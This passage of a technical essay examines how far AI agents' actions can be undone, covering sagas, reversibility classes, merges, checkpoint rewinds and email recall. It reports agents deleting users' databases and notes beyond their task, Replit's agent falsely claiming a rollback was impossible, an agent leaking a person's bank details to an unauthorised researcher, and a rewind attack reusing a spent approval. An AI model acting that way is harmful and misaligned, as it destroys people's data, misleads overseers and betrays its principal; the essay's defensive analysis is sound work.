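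A single mistake can have all three kinds of effect. Suppose the wrong prices in the price-list example were confidential discounts for the company's largest customer. The company can restore the old prices in the document. It can compensate for the three orders, either by honouring them at a loss or by cancelling them and offering something in return. But it has no remedy for having disclosed the discounts to 25 customers.

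Whether something counts as restored also depends on how much of it one looks at. A document returned to its old wording still has a new modification date and an extra entry in its version history. Most readers wouldn't care, but an auditor might.

### Gray's real actions

In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Jim Gray, a database researcher then at Tandem Computers, sorted actions by what has to happen to them if a transaction aborts. Some, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. The system can and must undo "protected" actions, such as changing a database record. Nobody can undo a "real" action once it is done, and Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings.

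A database uses a log to undo protected actions. Gray compares this log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus could follow the string back to the entrance, but doing so did not reverse his killing of the Minotaur.

Since nobody can undo a real action, Gray's rule is to defer it until the transaction commits. Until then, the system only records the action. Under this rule, an agent that updates prices and emails them in one transaction would send nothing if somebody aborted the update halfway. The rule doesn't help if the transaction commits with the wrong prices.

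Gray uses the term "compensating transaction" for a new transaction that corrects a committed one. For example, an employer that underpays someone can run another transaction to pay the difference. The employee ends up with the right amount, but perhaps too late to pay the rent on time. Gray took the idea from bookkeeping, where accountants correct an entry by adding a new one and never alter the original. A quarter of a century later, in The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), he said that decades of work on more elaborate kinds of undoing had had little success and that the accountants had been right.

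A "real" action in Gray's sense can't be undone by restoring the earlier state, but it may still be possible to compensate for it, so it is not necessarily irreversible. If a cash machine pays out $200 instead of $100, the bank can't pull the notes back, but it can debit the customer's account. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's records Gray's later remark that real actions need compensating actions.

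### A saga and a failed repair

Gray saw that transactions worked badly for jobs that last days and involve several organisations, such as booking a trip. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed handling such jobs as sagas, which are sequences of separately committed transactions. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions "amend" what the job has done so far.

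Suppose a company asks an agent to arrange for an employee to attend a conference. T1 to T4 are the steps, and actions C1 to C3 compensate for the first three.

| Step | Action | Result | Company's net spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Book a flight for $600 | Succeeds | $600 |
| T2 | Book a hotel for $400 | Succeeds | $1,000 |
| T3 | Book a $50 taxi from the airport to the hotel | Succeeds | $1,050 |
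| T4 | Buy a conference ticket | Fails, sold out | $1,050 |
| C3 | Cancel the taxi for a full refund | Succeeds | $1,000 |
| C2 | Cancel the hotel for a $40 fee | Succeeds | $640 |
| C1 | Cancel the flight for a $100 fee | Succeeds | $140 |

T4 needs no compensation because it had no effect, but the agent should be sure of this. If the agent simply received no reply, the purchase may still go through, and the company could end up with a ticket and no way to get there. The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Cancelling the hotel first would leave a taxi booked to a hotel where nobody is staying.

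The saga has worked as intended, but the company has no trip and has lost $140. In *ACTA*, a formal treatment of sagas, Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) write that compensation "nullifies" the completed steps, but "amend" seems the better word. According to arc42's *saga pattern*, an entry in a reference work for software architects, audit records and anything that others saw while the saga was running remain afterward. For example, the hotel may have turned away another guest while the agent held the room.

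Now suppose C2 fails because the hotel's website crashes. The agent has cancelled the taxi, but the company is still paying $1,000 for a room and a flight it doesn't need. The agent can try again, but the website may have cancelled the room before crashing, and a second request shouldn't then incur a second fee. Gray therefore required undo operations to be restartable, meaning that repeating a successful one changes nothing. His systems checked a version or sequence number first. A booking reference can serve the same purpose if the hotel's software checks whether the booking is still active.

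The agent also has to decide what to do about the flight while it waits. In strict reverse order, C1 can't run until C2 has succeeded. If the airline stops giving refunds at midnight, waiting could cost the company $500. Cancelling the flight doesn't depend on cancelling the hotel, so it would be sensible to cancel the flight without waiting. If the hotel cancellation then never succeeds, the company loses $500 in total, instead of the $1,000 it would have lost if the agent had waited past midnight.

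When nothing else works, Gray suggested that the compensating transaction send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". He conceded that this "may not seem very satisfying", but it is still better than starting from nothing. In his design, each completed step logs the details of its own compensation, so the person can see what the agent booked and what remains to be cancelled.

A saga's guarantee depends on its compensations eventually succeeding. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham's framework includes a rule that one transaction must commit if another aborts, which is useful for compensations. A database can enforce this rule for its own records, but the company's software cannot make a hotel accept a cancellation.

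Some sagas also reach a step after which going back no longer makes sense. arc42 calls this step the pivot, and the software should be able to retry the steps after it until they work. If the agent buys a non-refundable conference ticket and then fails to register the employee's name, it should keep retrying the registration.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that applies sagas to AI agents. It generates the compensating actions before the job starts and runs them in reverse order if something fails. But a language model can easily write "cancel the hotel" without checking whether the hotel allows cancellation.

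### Counting the tools an agent could use

In a saga, a step fails. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a different problem, in which every step works but the user changes the instructions halfway through. They put each action in one of four classes:

| Class | Definition | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| I, idempotent | Does not change the outside world | Reading a file, querying a database |
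| R, reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| K, compensable | Has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Sending an email, then a correction; cancelling a booking for a fee |
| X, irreversible | Has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost | A settled payment; deleting unique data without a backup |

The name of class I is unfortunate, because an action is normally called idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting a price to $10 is idempotent in that sense, but it changes the state of the world.

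If an action conflicts with the user's new instructions, its class determines how hard it is to recover. Class I actions take no effort to undo, and class R actions usually take little. For class K, the agent must compensate for the action's effects, and for class X, it can't fully satisfy the new instructions. These consequences follow directly from the definitions, so even a more capable model can't avoid them once the action is done.

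Zhai and colleagues then define the reversibility ratio of a task, written ρ:

**ρ = (number of available tools in class I or R) ÷ (number of available tools)**

Suppose an agent has five tools. It can read a calendar (I), save a draft (R), send an email (K), book a room with a cancellation fee (K) and make a bank transfer that settles at once (X). Two of the five tools are in class I or R, so ρ = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

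The claimed corollary is that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with an unavoidable cost. For ten steps with these five tools, that is 0.6 × 10 = 6. But ρ is calculated from the tools an agent has, while the cost depends on which of them it uses and how often. If an agent reads the calendar six times, saves three drafts and sends one email, only the email has an unavoidable cost.

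If q is the share of steps that use a class K or X tool, the expected number of such steps is q × n. The corollary holds only if q is at least 1 − ρ, as it would be if the agent used every tool equally often. Zhai and colleagues don't state that assumption, and it is unlikely to hold, since agents tend to read a lot before they act. The assumption also isn't enough, because an action causes a problem only if it conflicts with the new instructions. An email that is still correct, for example, needs no correction.

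Their own case study contradicts the corollary. The ratio was 0.25, and the agent had taken nine steps when the user replaced an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue. The formula gives a minimum of 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 costly actions, but the agent had taken only one. The researchers designed every scenario so that the first compensable action came at step nine, so the low count wasn't due to chance.

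Another weakness is that adding read-only tools raises the ratio without making any action easier to undo. For example, five more lookup tools could raise ρ from 0.4 to 0.7, but the email and the bank transfer would be as hard to remedy as before. Counting the actions an agent has taken, rather than its tools, would only partly fix this. The ratio would also lose much of its appeal, because it would no longer be known before the task begins.

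Kang and colleagues score each undo step in a sequence from 0 to 1, with partial scores for compensation that loses something. The whole sequence gets the lowest of these scores rather than their average, so a single irreversible action brings it to zero however many harmless ones surround it. They describe the resulting recovery path as a hypothesis, because people wrote the underlying rules by hand and a path that works in theory may still fail.

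The experiments in *Revisable by Design* are better evidence for a more modest claim, that compensable actions make a change of plan take more work. They compared several ways of handling a revision in 1,008 runs with simulated tools. Restarting from scratch threw away 11.4 completed steps on average. The paper's own method goes back only to the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, which wasted 0.8 steps. A language model graded the results about equally, at 3.17 and 3.07 out of 5. As written, the method compensates for the oldest action first, the reverse of the order in a saga. The main experiment hardly tested this order, because the revision always arrived straight after the first action that might need compensation.

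The grades for their method fell from 3.70 when every tool was in class I or R to 2.92 at a ratio of 0.25. Not all of that comes from having to undo things. An agent that received the revised instructions at the start, and so had nothing to undo, also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36. The gap between the two grew from 0.19 to 0.44, according to the paper's table. (The accompanying text gives 0.87 for the larger gap, which doesn't match.)

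### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi set stricter conditions for calling an action restorable, and all three must hold:

1. There is a full record of the earlier state, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made beforehand.
2. The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

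An action can fail any one of these conditions and meet the other two. If an agent overwrites a private file without keeping a copy, the action fails only the condition that requires a record. If it removes someone from a group and only an administrator can add members, everybody knows the earlier state, but the principal lacks the authority to restore it. If it publishes a confidential report for an hour, the principal can take the page down, but the action still fails the third condition.

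Waghmare and Sufi's five classes, R0 to R4, build on these conditions. They applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Sufi later reviewed a sample of the labels.

| Class | Criterion | Tools in the registry | Tools in the review | Labels the review kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside | 333 (62.1%) | 34 | 28 |
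| R1, restorable | Meets all three conditions | 31 (5.8%) | 31 | 1 |
| R2, compensable | A known action reaches an accepted equivalent state at a bounded, knowable cost | 18 (3.4%) | 18 | 5 |
| R3, hard to recover | Needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort | 39 (7.3%) | 33 | 11 |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction or another effect beyond recall or compensation | 115 (21.5%) | 34 | 30 |

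The R3 class covers cases where recovery may well be possible but the principal can't count on achieving it alone, so it isn't a fourth outcome alongside restoration, compensation and irreversibility. It also includes every change to access rights, credentials, availability or physical things. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this mixes two criteria.

If R0 and R1 are treated as rough equivalents of classes I and R, the whole registry has a reversibility ratio of 364 ÷ 536, or about 0.68. The ratio is this high mostly because it counts tools that change nothing. Of the 203 tools that do change something, 31 are restorable and 115 are irreversible.

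These figures describe tools, so they are compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. Agents may use the irreversible tools less often, and the two studies also used different definitions.

The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, leaving two payment tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of his ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher (harder to undo) and six were lower. Waghmare and Sufi caution that these results neither show independent agreement nor measure accuracy. Sufi is a coauthor, and for 139 of the tools he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Some proposals contained errors. One described a browser's search tool as having no effect, although the tool has an option that saves the results to a file.

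The 51% match rate also reflects the choice of sample, which included every R1 and R2 tool. These tools are rare in the registry but account for most of the changed labels, so weighting each class by its actual size would raise the match rate to about 74%. Neither figure shows which labels are right. Of the 31 restorable labels, the review kept one and changed 15 to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. Disagreements across the review arose partly from different assumptions about whether outsiders had seen the change and who could carry out the repair. Writing down those assumptions matters most for the restorable label.

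### Whether a sent email has a remedy

Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message. Kang and colleagues give a score of zero to external side effects, which presumably include an email to a customer.

These researchers disagree about what a repair has to achieve, though none of them disputes that a correction is possible or that the recipient may remember the original. Zhai and colleagues require the result to be acceptable under the user's new instructions. If the agent has emailed everyone about an indoor dinner and the user now wants a barbecue, a second email announcing the barbecue is enough. For Waghmare and Sufi, it matters that outsiders still have what the agent gave them, which a second email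 does not change.

Each view fits some emails better than others, because an email can both create a false belief and disclose information. A correction can fix the false belief if the recipient reads it before acting, but it can't undo the disclosure. A prompt correction would solve most of the problem if the company's wrong prices were typing errors. But if they were another customer's confidential discounts, the recipients would still know those discounts after learning which prices apply to them.

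Waghmare and Sufi's label is the safer one before an agent sends an email, when nobody has checked the contents. It is less useful afterwards, because it puts a mistyped price and a leaked medical record in the same class. It also fits poorly with their own criterion for R4, which describes effects that nobody can recall or compensate for. A company can often compensate for a mistyped price, but if it took the label literally, it might not send a correction.

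Waghmare and Sufi say their rule also needs clearer guidance on when to count automatic side effects. If an agent edits a shared document and the software automatically notifies its followers, they class the edit by whether the document can be restored and ignore the notification. A reviewer who counted the notification as disclosure would choose a higher class.

Both papers also judge compensation from the principal's side. Zhai and colleagues refer to the user's instructions, and Waghmare and Sufi refer to what the principal accepts. Neither requires the recipient to agree. A company may consider an apology enough, but a customer who has already resold the goods at a price based on the wrong list may want much more.

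### Who repairs it, where and how soon

One person may be able to undo an action that another cannot. For example, an agent might delete the only recording of an interview from a shared drive that keeps deleted files for 30 days, when nobody has another backup.

| Who attempts the repair, and when | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The agent, the same day, without access to deleted files | It can't restore the recording itself |
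| The drive's administrator, the same day | Restoration |
| The interviewer, after 30 days, if the interviewee will talk again | Compensation, with a new interview |
| Anyone, after 30 days, if the interviewee has died | No remedy |

Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the deletion is hard to recover from if the principal has to ask the administrator, but could be restorable if the principal is the administrator. An agent's opinion about whether an action can be undone is unreliable. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he then carried one out.

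Whether lost work can be recovered also depends on the setting. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by closing browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the closed tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Opening the same address afresh didn't restore it in any of the three. If the page had saved each keystroke on the computer, the text returned in every case, whereas unsaved text in a rich-text editor was always lost. They tested only two short drafts per condition and operated Safari differently, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. Still, the results make it hard to justify a single label for "close tab". The registry classifies closing the browser as hard to recover from, while Sufi's review classifies it as irreversible.

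Actions usually become harder to undo with time, because airlines stop giving refunds and companies delete old backups. Zhai and colleagues varied when the revision arrived in 8,400 runs with a scripted stand-in for the language model. When it arrived before any compensable or irreversible action, every method did equally well. When it arrived after all those actions were complete, all methods scored between 2.89 and 3.11 out of 5, and even starting from scratch did little better than ignoring the revision.

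## Why a restored document or database may still be wrong

Suppose the company in the price-list example restores the last copy of the document from before 09:00. The wrong prices disappear, but so does the colleague's edit from 09:10. The copy also contains the old prices that the agent was supposed to update, so somebody still has to enter the right ones.

"Restoring the document" could mean returning it to its original state, or removing the agent's mistake while keeping the legitimate changes other people have made since. The results are the same only if nobody else has edited the document since the agent did. If the agent makes edit a to the original document s, and a colleague then makes edit w, the document is now w(a(s)). Restoring the old copy gives s, but the company wants w(s), the original with only the colleague's edit. No backup contains that version because it has never existed,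 so somebody has to construct it.

### How a three-way merge works

Programmers normally use a three-way merge to combine two people's edits to the same original. The company can use one to remove a mistake by treating the undo as one of the two edits. It needs three versions of the document: the one before the agent's edit, the one right after it, and the current one.

1. Start from the version the agent left.
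2. Compare it with the version from before the agent's edit. The differences are the changes that would undo the mistake.
3. Compare it with the current version. The differences are the later work.
4. Apply both sets of changes wherever they affect different passages.
5. If both sets change the same passage in different ways, leave it for a person.

Suppose the agent changed the price of a lamp from $40 to $24, and the colleague then changed the delivery time.

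| Passage | Before the agent's edit | Version the agent left | Current version | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | $40 | $24 | $24 | $40 |
| Delivery | Five days | Five days | Three days | Three days |
| Returns | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

Another reason to keep the wrong version is that the merge needs it as well as the original. With only the original and the current document, the software would find two differences but couldn't identify which one was the mistake.

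Now suppose the colleague also saw the $24 and added $3 for better packaging. One set of changes turns $24 into $40, and the other turns it into $27. The right answer may be $43, but only someone who knows why the colleague changed the price can tell. The software should therefore leave the passage alone and ask a person.

Textual overlap is only a rough guide to whether two edits conflict. If the colleague had corrected the spelling of "lamp" on the same line as the price, a program that compares whole lines would defer unnecessarily. Missing a real conflict is worse. If the colleague had written "all our lamps now cost under $30" in the introduction, the merge would run without warning and leave a false sentence above the corrected price.

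### Tests on files and databases

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. They tried each method in four situations on four small files that differed in character set and line endings, for a total of 48 observations. For each method and situation, the result was the same on all four files.

| Situation | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore it only if nobody has edited the file since | Three-way merge |
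|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Later work lost | Deferred | Mistake removed, later work kept |
| Later edit to the same line | Later work lost | Deferred | Deferred |
| No saved copy | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked |

Restoring the whole copy lost the later work in all eight cases that had any. The merge kept that work in all eight but removed the mistake in only four. Deferring protects the colleague's work but leaves the mistake in place.

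The researchers also ran six tools for Git and SQLite in 16 situations, each with two sets of sample text. Git is the program most software developers use to save successive versions of their code, each called a commit. SQLite is a small database program.

Git's "soft reset", which makes the previous commit the latest one again and leaves the files alone, worked for an ordinary commit by an agent. But when the agent had committed while a merge was pending, the reset brought back the files and lost three markers that Git uses to record that a merge is in progress. This result counts against Waghmare and Sufi's labelling of the tool as restorable.

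The soft reset did more harm when a contributor had added a commit after the agent's. The command in the test undid only the latest commit, so it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on the disk. A check prevented this by deferring the reset if the latest commit was no longer the agent's.

In SQLite, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action but also destroyed the row. The database now matched its original state, so a test that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

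Another SQLite test had the opposite result. An agent changed a value in one row, and someone later changed a different row. The undo command restored the agent's row only if it still held the agent's value. This removed the mistake and kept the later change, so the database correctly differed from its original state. When the later change was to the same row, the condition was not met and the new value stayed. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test should check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

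The failures in these experiments are more informative than the successes. One lost row is enough to show that deleting the table is unsafe if other people may have used it. Four successful merges of tiny files are little evidence that merging would work on a 60-page contract. The researchers chose the situations to test particular claims, so their figures don't estimate how often recovery works in practice. They also wrote the recovery procedures for the tests and didn't include them in their released software. In every test, the later edit was complete before recovery began, but on a shared drive a colleague might save a change after the software has checked for one and before it restores the old copy.

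### When the saved copy is old

A restored copy may also be missing its owner's latest changes. In their browser tests, Waghmare and Sufi included a page that saved a draft only after the first edit. Opening the page again from its address brought back that early draft in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Reopening the closed tab recovered the final text in Chromium and Firefox, but only the early draft in Safari. An early draft is in one way more dangerous than an empty text box, because the writer may not notice that anything is missing.

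Recovery also depends on where the copy is kept. When the researchers restarted Chromium and Firefox under the same user profile, text that the page had saved on the computer at every keystroke came back, but none came back under a separate profile.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, it told him that it had accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he restored all the files from the version history in Dropbox, an online file storage service. The deletion had left that history intact, but the agent may have been able to reach it too. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire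 syllabus* reports that the agent asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox or whether it should try again through the browser. Baude probably had little later work to lose by restoring the files, because he had been away only for lunch.

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding program Cursor, hit a login problem in a test environment on a Friday afternoon and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the database. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds, and that the hosting company, Railway, kept the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest backup he could recover was three months old.

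On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The old backup also didn't match the records of outside services. Businesses that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months had no account in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected these mismatches to take weeks to sort out.

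Railway then recovered the missing data, as Crane confirmed in a post of 27 April quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's account of the backups differs from Crane's. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. He doesn't say which copy Railway used. If he is right, the backups had survived, but PocketOS couldn't get at them on Saturday, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

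Abdelwahab says the customer is "back up with all their data", which refers to Friday's data. By then PocketOS had been running on the old backup and adding reconstructed bookings to it, and its customers had presumably added new ones. Replacing that database with Friday's would have erased the weekend's work. Combining the two could have entered the same booking twice or booked one car for two people. This is the same problem as with the price list, except that the later work was largely repairs.

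### Rewinding the agent's memory

A checkpoint is a saved state of files, a database or an agent's working memory that someone can restore. That memory is mostly the conversation so far, including the agent's tool calls and their results. Products differ in what they rewind, and problems arise when the agent's memory and the world go back to different points.

| What goes back | What stays as it was | Likely mistake afterwards |
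|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory | Files and outside services | Repeating an action it has already taken |
| Files | The agent's memory and outside services | Relying on changes that no longer exist |
| The agent's memory and files | Outside services | Sending an email or a payment again |

In the Replit incident of July 2025, an agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, and a rollback recovered the data. The rollback appears to have undone much more than the deletion. The Stack (2025) quotes a description of the feature saying that it removes later edits by both the user and the AI, database changes, and the AI's conversation. Such a rollback could restore a database but discard hours of the user's own work. It would also leave the agent with no record of the deletion, so someone would have to tell it what had happened.

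When the agent wrongly ruled out a rollback, it also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, according to Lemkin's posts in LatestLY (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made this up or didn't know the recovery options. Either way, he could have spent days rebuilding data he was able to restore.

Rewinding can also cause trouble for people and programs that have used the agent's results. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a failed agent returning to a local checkpoint after others have acted on its output. Suppose an agent calculates a sales forecast, a colleague orders stock based on it, and the agent then crashes. After the restoration, the agent may produce a different forecast. The order remains, but the forecast behind it no longer appears in the agent's history. The researchers say that restarting the whole task would be safer but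 wasteful.

### How a restored agent pays twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a duplicate payment. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a unique reference number, and the bank transfers the money. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt, but the service's garbled reply crashes the agent. The surrounding software automatically restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

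Banks and payment companies guard against repeated requests by ignoring a second request with the same reference. This works with ordinary programs, which can retry by sending exactly the same request. A language model writes the request again and generates a new reference, so the bank treats the retry as a second legitimate payment. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

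The researchers tested this with Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restoration produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten trials without a restoration did. This is good evidence that the restoration caused the duplicates in this set-up, but it doesn't show how often duplicates happen elsewhere, since the trials used one model and placed the checkpoint just before the payment. A reference that existed before the checkpoint, such as Bob's invoice number, would presumably have survived the restoration and let the bank detect the duplicate.

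Rewinding an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. In another of their examples, a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent still holds the approval and has no record of having used it. The attack worked in both trials in which the server checked only that the approval was genuine. It failed whenever the server kept its own list of used approvals, because rewinding the agent could not change that list.

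Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 systems for building or running agents and found none that guaranteed an outside action would happen only once. Users had reported resent emails, repeated charges and tools that ran twice. Google warns in its agent toolkit documentation that rewinding cannot undo effects outside the toolkit. Cursor users complained that undoing one agent's work also reverted unrelated agents' work. The survey relies on complaints and documentation, so it shows that these faults are widespread across products but not how often a user encounters them.

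### Keeping a record of outside effects

*ACRFence* proposes keeping a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent, where a restoration doesn't erase it. For each call, the log records the tool, the details of the request and the circumstances. After a restoration, a second language model compares each new call with the log:

- If the new call means the same as an earlier one, the software returns the earlier response and doesn't run the call. The agent learns that Bob has his $500, and the bank receives nothing.
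- If the call differs in substance, for instance because it names another recipient, the software blocks it and shows the agent the earlier record. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch of the task.
- If the call would reuse a spent approval, the software tells the agent before it tries.

The second model has to separate details that change from run to run, such as reference numbers and times, from those that express what the user wants, such as the amount and the recipient. It will sometimes get this wrong. Suppose the user owes Bob two payments of $500 and the agent had made only one before the crash. If the model mistakes the second for a repeat, it returns the old receipt, and the agent reports a payment that never took place. That may be harder to notice than a duplicate payment, because nothing unusual appears on the bank statement.

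Zheng and colleagues have tested the problem but not yet built their solution, and they say that the model that does the comparing needs further study. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tests how five agent frameworks behave when they resume from a checkpoint. It also supplies a repair of the same general kind, built into the software that saves and loads checkpoints.

### Rewinding with a memory of the failed attempt

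Other researchers use rewinding to help agents finish long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent rewound with no record of a failed attempt may repeat it, so these systems restore the earlier state but keep some notes on the attempt.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's conversation and working folder together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks a checkpoint and writes a summary of what it has learned, such as which ideas turned out to be false. The software then restores the conversation and files and adds the summary. It reads the steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of running them again, so emails sent during those steps don't go out twice.

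*AgentRewind* tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements that the agent had to meet in order. An agent that carried on after each failed check completed 62.2% of the assignments with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The paper's method did better with both models. It also beat restarting from scratch with notes and having another model review each action for safety beforehand. With GPT-5.4, the safety review did markedly worse than carrying on, perhaps because it blocked actions that the agent needed.

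These tests judged success only by what was inside an environment the software could check. Zhuang and colleagues state that the system restores only the working folder and can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the agent emailed a customer during the abandoned attempt, it could send another email unless its own summary happens to mention the first.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, pay more attention to which notes an agent should keep after a rewind. Suppose an agent in a simulated house finds a key in a drawer, picks it up and is later rewound to before it opened the drawer. It should keep the note that the drawer contains a key, but not a note that it is holding the key, which would now be false. Their system keeps the goal, general knowledge of the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the last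 failure, and deliberately leaves out the agent's current state.

A reviewing model also checks the agent's progress at intervals, and more often when progress looks doubtful, so the system doesn't rely on the agent to notice that it is stuck. A request from the agent to go back only triggers another review. If the reviewer agrees, the system looks for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent, to keep as much good work as possible. Returning from step t to step r is a rollback of depth k = t − r. A rollback of depth zero corrects only the notes and leaves the environment unchanged.

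Across three sets of long tasks, this raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods it was compared with. Yu and colleagues also prove that the best possible result with their system is at least as good as with simpler methods that restrict how far back an agent can go. This is a modest result, since having more options can't make the best one worse, and it doesn't show that a language model will choose well among them.

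Their rule for notes works when the rollback restores the world, as it can in a simulation. The rule treats anything that depended on an undone action as history, which the agent must check again before relying on it. After a payment to Bob, this could mislead the agent. Its memory has gone back to before the transfer, but the money has still left the account, so it needs to keep "Bob has been paid" as a present fact. A rewind tool used outside a simulation would have to determine, for each effect, whether the rollback reversed it.

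## What deleting or recalling a message leaves behind

A message is harder to take back than a file. Sending it puts copies on computers the sender doesn't control, and anyone who reads it learns what it says. Suppose one of the 25 emails with the wrong prices went to a lamp shop, and the company that sent it now wants to get rid of it.

### Where one email goes

The email starts in the agent's Sent folder. The company's mail server passes it to the shop's mail server, which puts it in the shop's inbox. The buyer's phone may show a notification with the subject and the first line. The buyer can then reply to the email or forward it.

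| Where the email is | Who controls it | What the company can delete |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's Sent folder | The company | That copy |
| The company's mail server, archive and backups | The company or its provider | The current copy, and older ones if an administrator removes them |
| The shop's inbox, archive and backups | The shop or its provider | Nothing |
| A notification on the buyer's phone | The buyer | Nothing |
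| Replies and forwards | Whoever received them | Only replies to the company |
| The buyer's memory | Nobody | Nothing |

Deleting the email from the Sent folder is easy but nearly useless, because the shop still has its copy. It also removes the company's most convenient record of what it told the shop. Microsoft warns users of Outlook.com, its email service for personal accounts, that they can't control a message once they have sent it.

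When someone deletes a message, the replies to it are easy to overlook. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers tried to break a group of AI agents that had their own email accounts. One agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of an invented owner, who had sent a shop his social security number and bank account number with a refund request. A researcher with no authority over the agent asked it for the text of recent emails, which included the shop's short acknowledgement. Because the acknowledgement referred back to the owner's request, the agent supplied both numbers along with it. Many replies quote the message they answer, so deleting the original leaves the same details in those replies.

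Deleting an email doesn't remove any notes an agent has written about it elsewhere. The agents in this study ran on OpenClaw, which gives each agent a daily log that the agent adds to and never rewrites.

### Holding a message back and recalling it

With "Undo send", the email service waits a few seconds before sending a message, and the sender can cancel during that time. Gmail's default delay is five seconds, according to Levine (2023) in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists the other settings as 10, 20 and 30 seconds. Once the delay ends, the email cannot be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Outlook.com offers a delay of five or 10 seconds, but users have to turn the feature on.

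An email cancelled during the delay never reaches the recipient. But the delay is short compared with the time people need to notice an agent's mistake. In the price-list example, the agent sends an email every six seconds and stops at 09:03:30. If each email had waited 30 seconds, the company could still have cancelled the last five, and 20 customers would have received the wrong prices instead of 25. With a three-minute delay, the company could have cancelled all 25. Gmail offers its undo button to a person who has just pressed Send, so an agent that sends email through other software may not get the delay at all.

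Recall works after delivery, on a copy that the recipient may have read. In Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, the service tries to delete a recalled message permanently from each recipient's mailbox, and it keeps trying for up to 24 hours if it can't do so at once (Microsoft, *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*). This works only within one organisation, where the same service runs both mailboxes.

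Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether recall works on messages that have already been opened. Its support page for Outlook users says that recall works only on unopened messages. The technical documentation says that recall also deletes read messages unless an administrator has turned this off, and that a notice in Outlook saying otherwise is out of date. The support page is probably out of date too.

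Even a successful recall can leave copies behind. The service can delete a copy that the recipient's mailbox automatically forwarded to another mailbox in the same organisation, but not one that the recipient forwarded by hand or that went outside the organisation. If a mailbox is on legal hold, meaning the organisation must preserve its contents for a lawsuit, the recalled message still appears in searches for evidence. The sender gets a report on whether each recall succeeded, but success means only that the service deleted the message from the mailbox.

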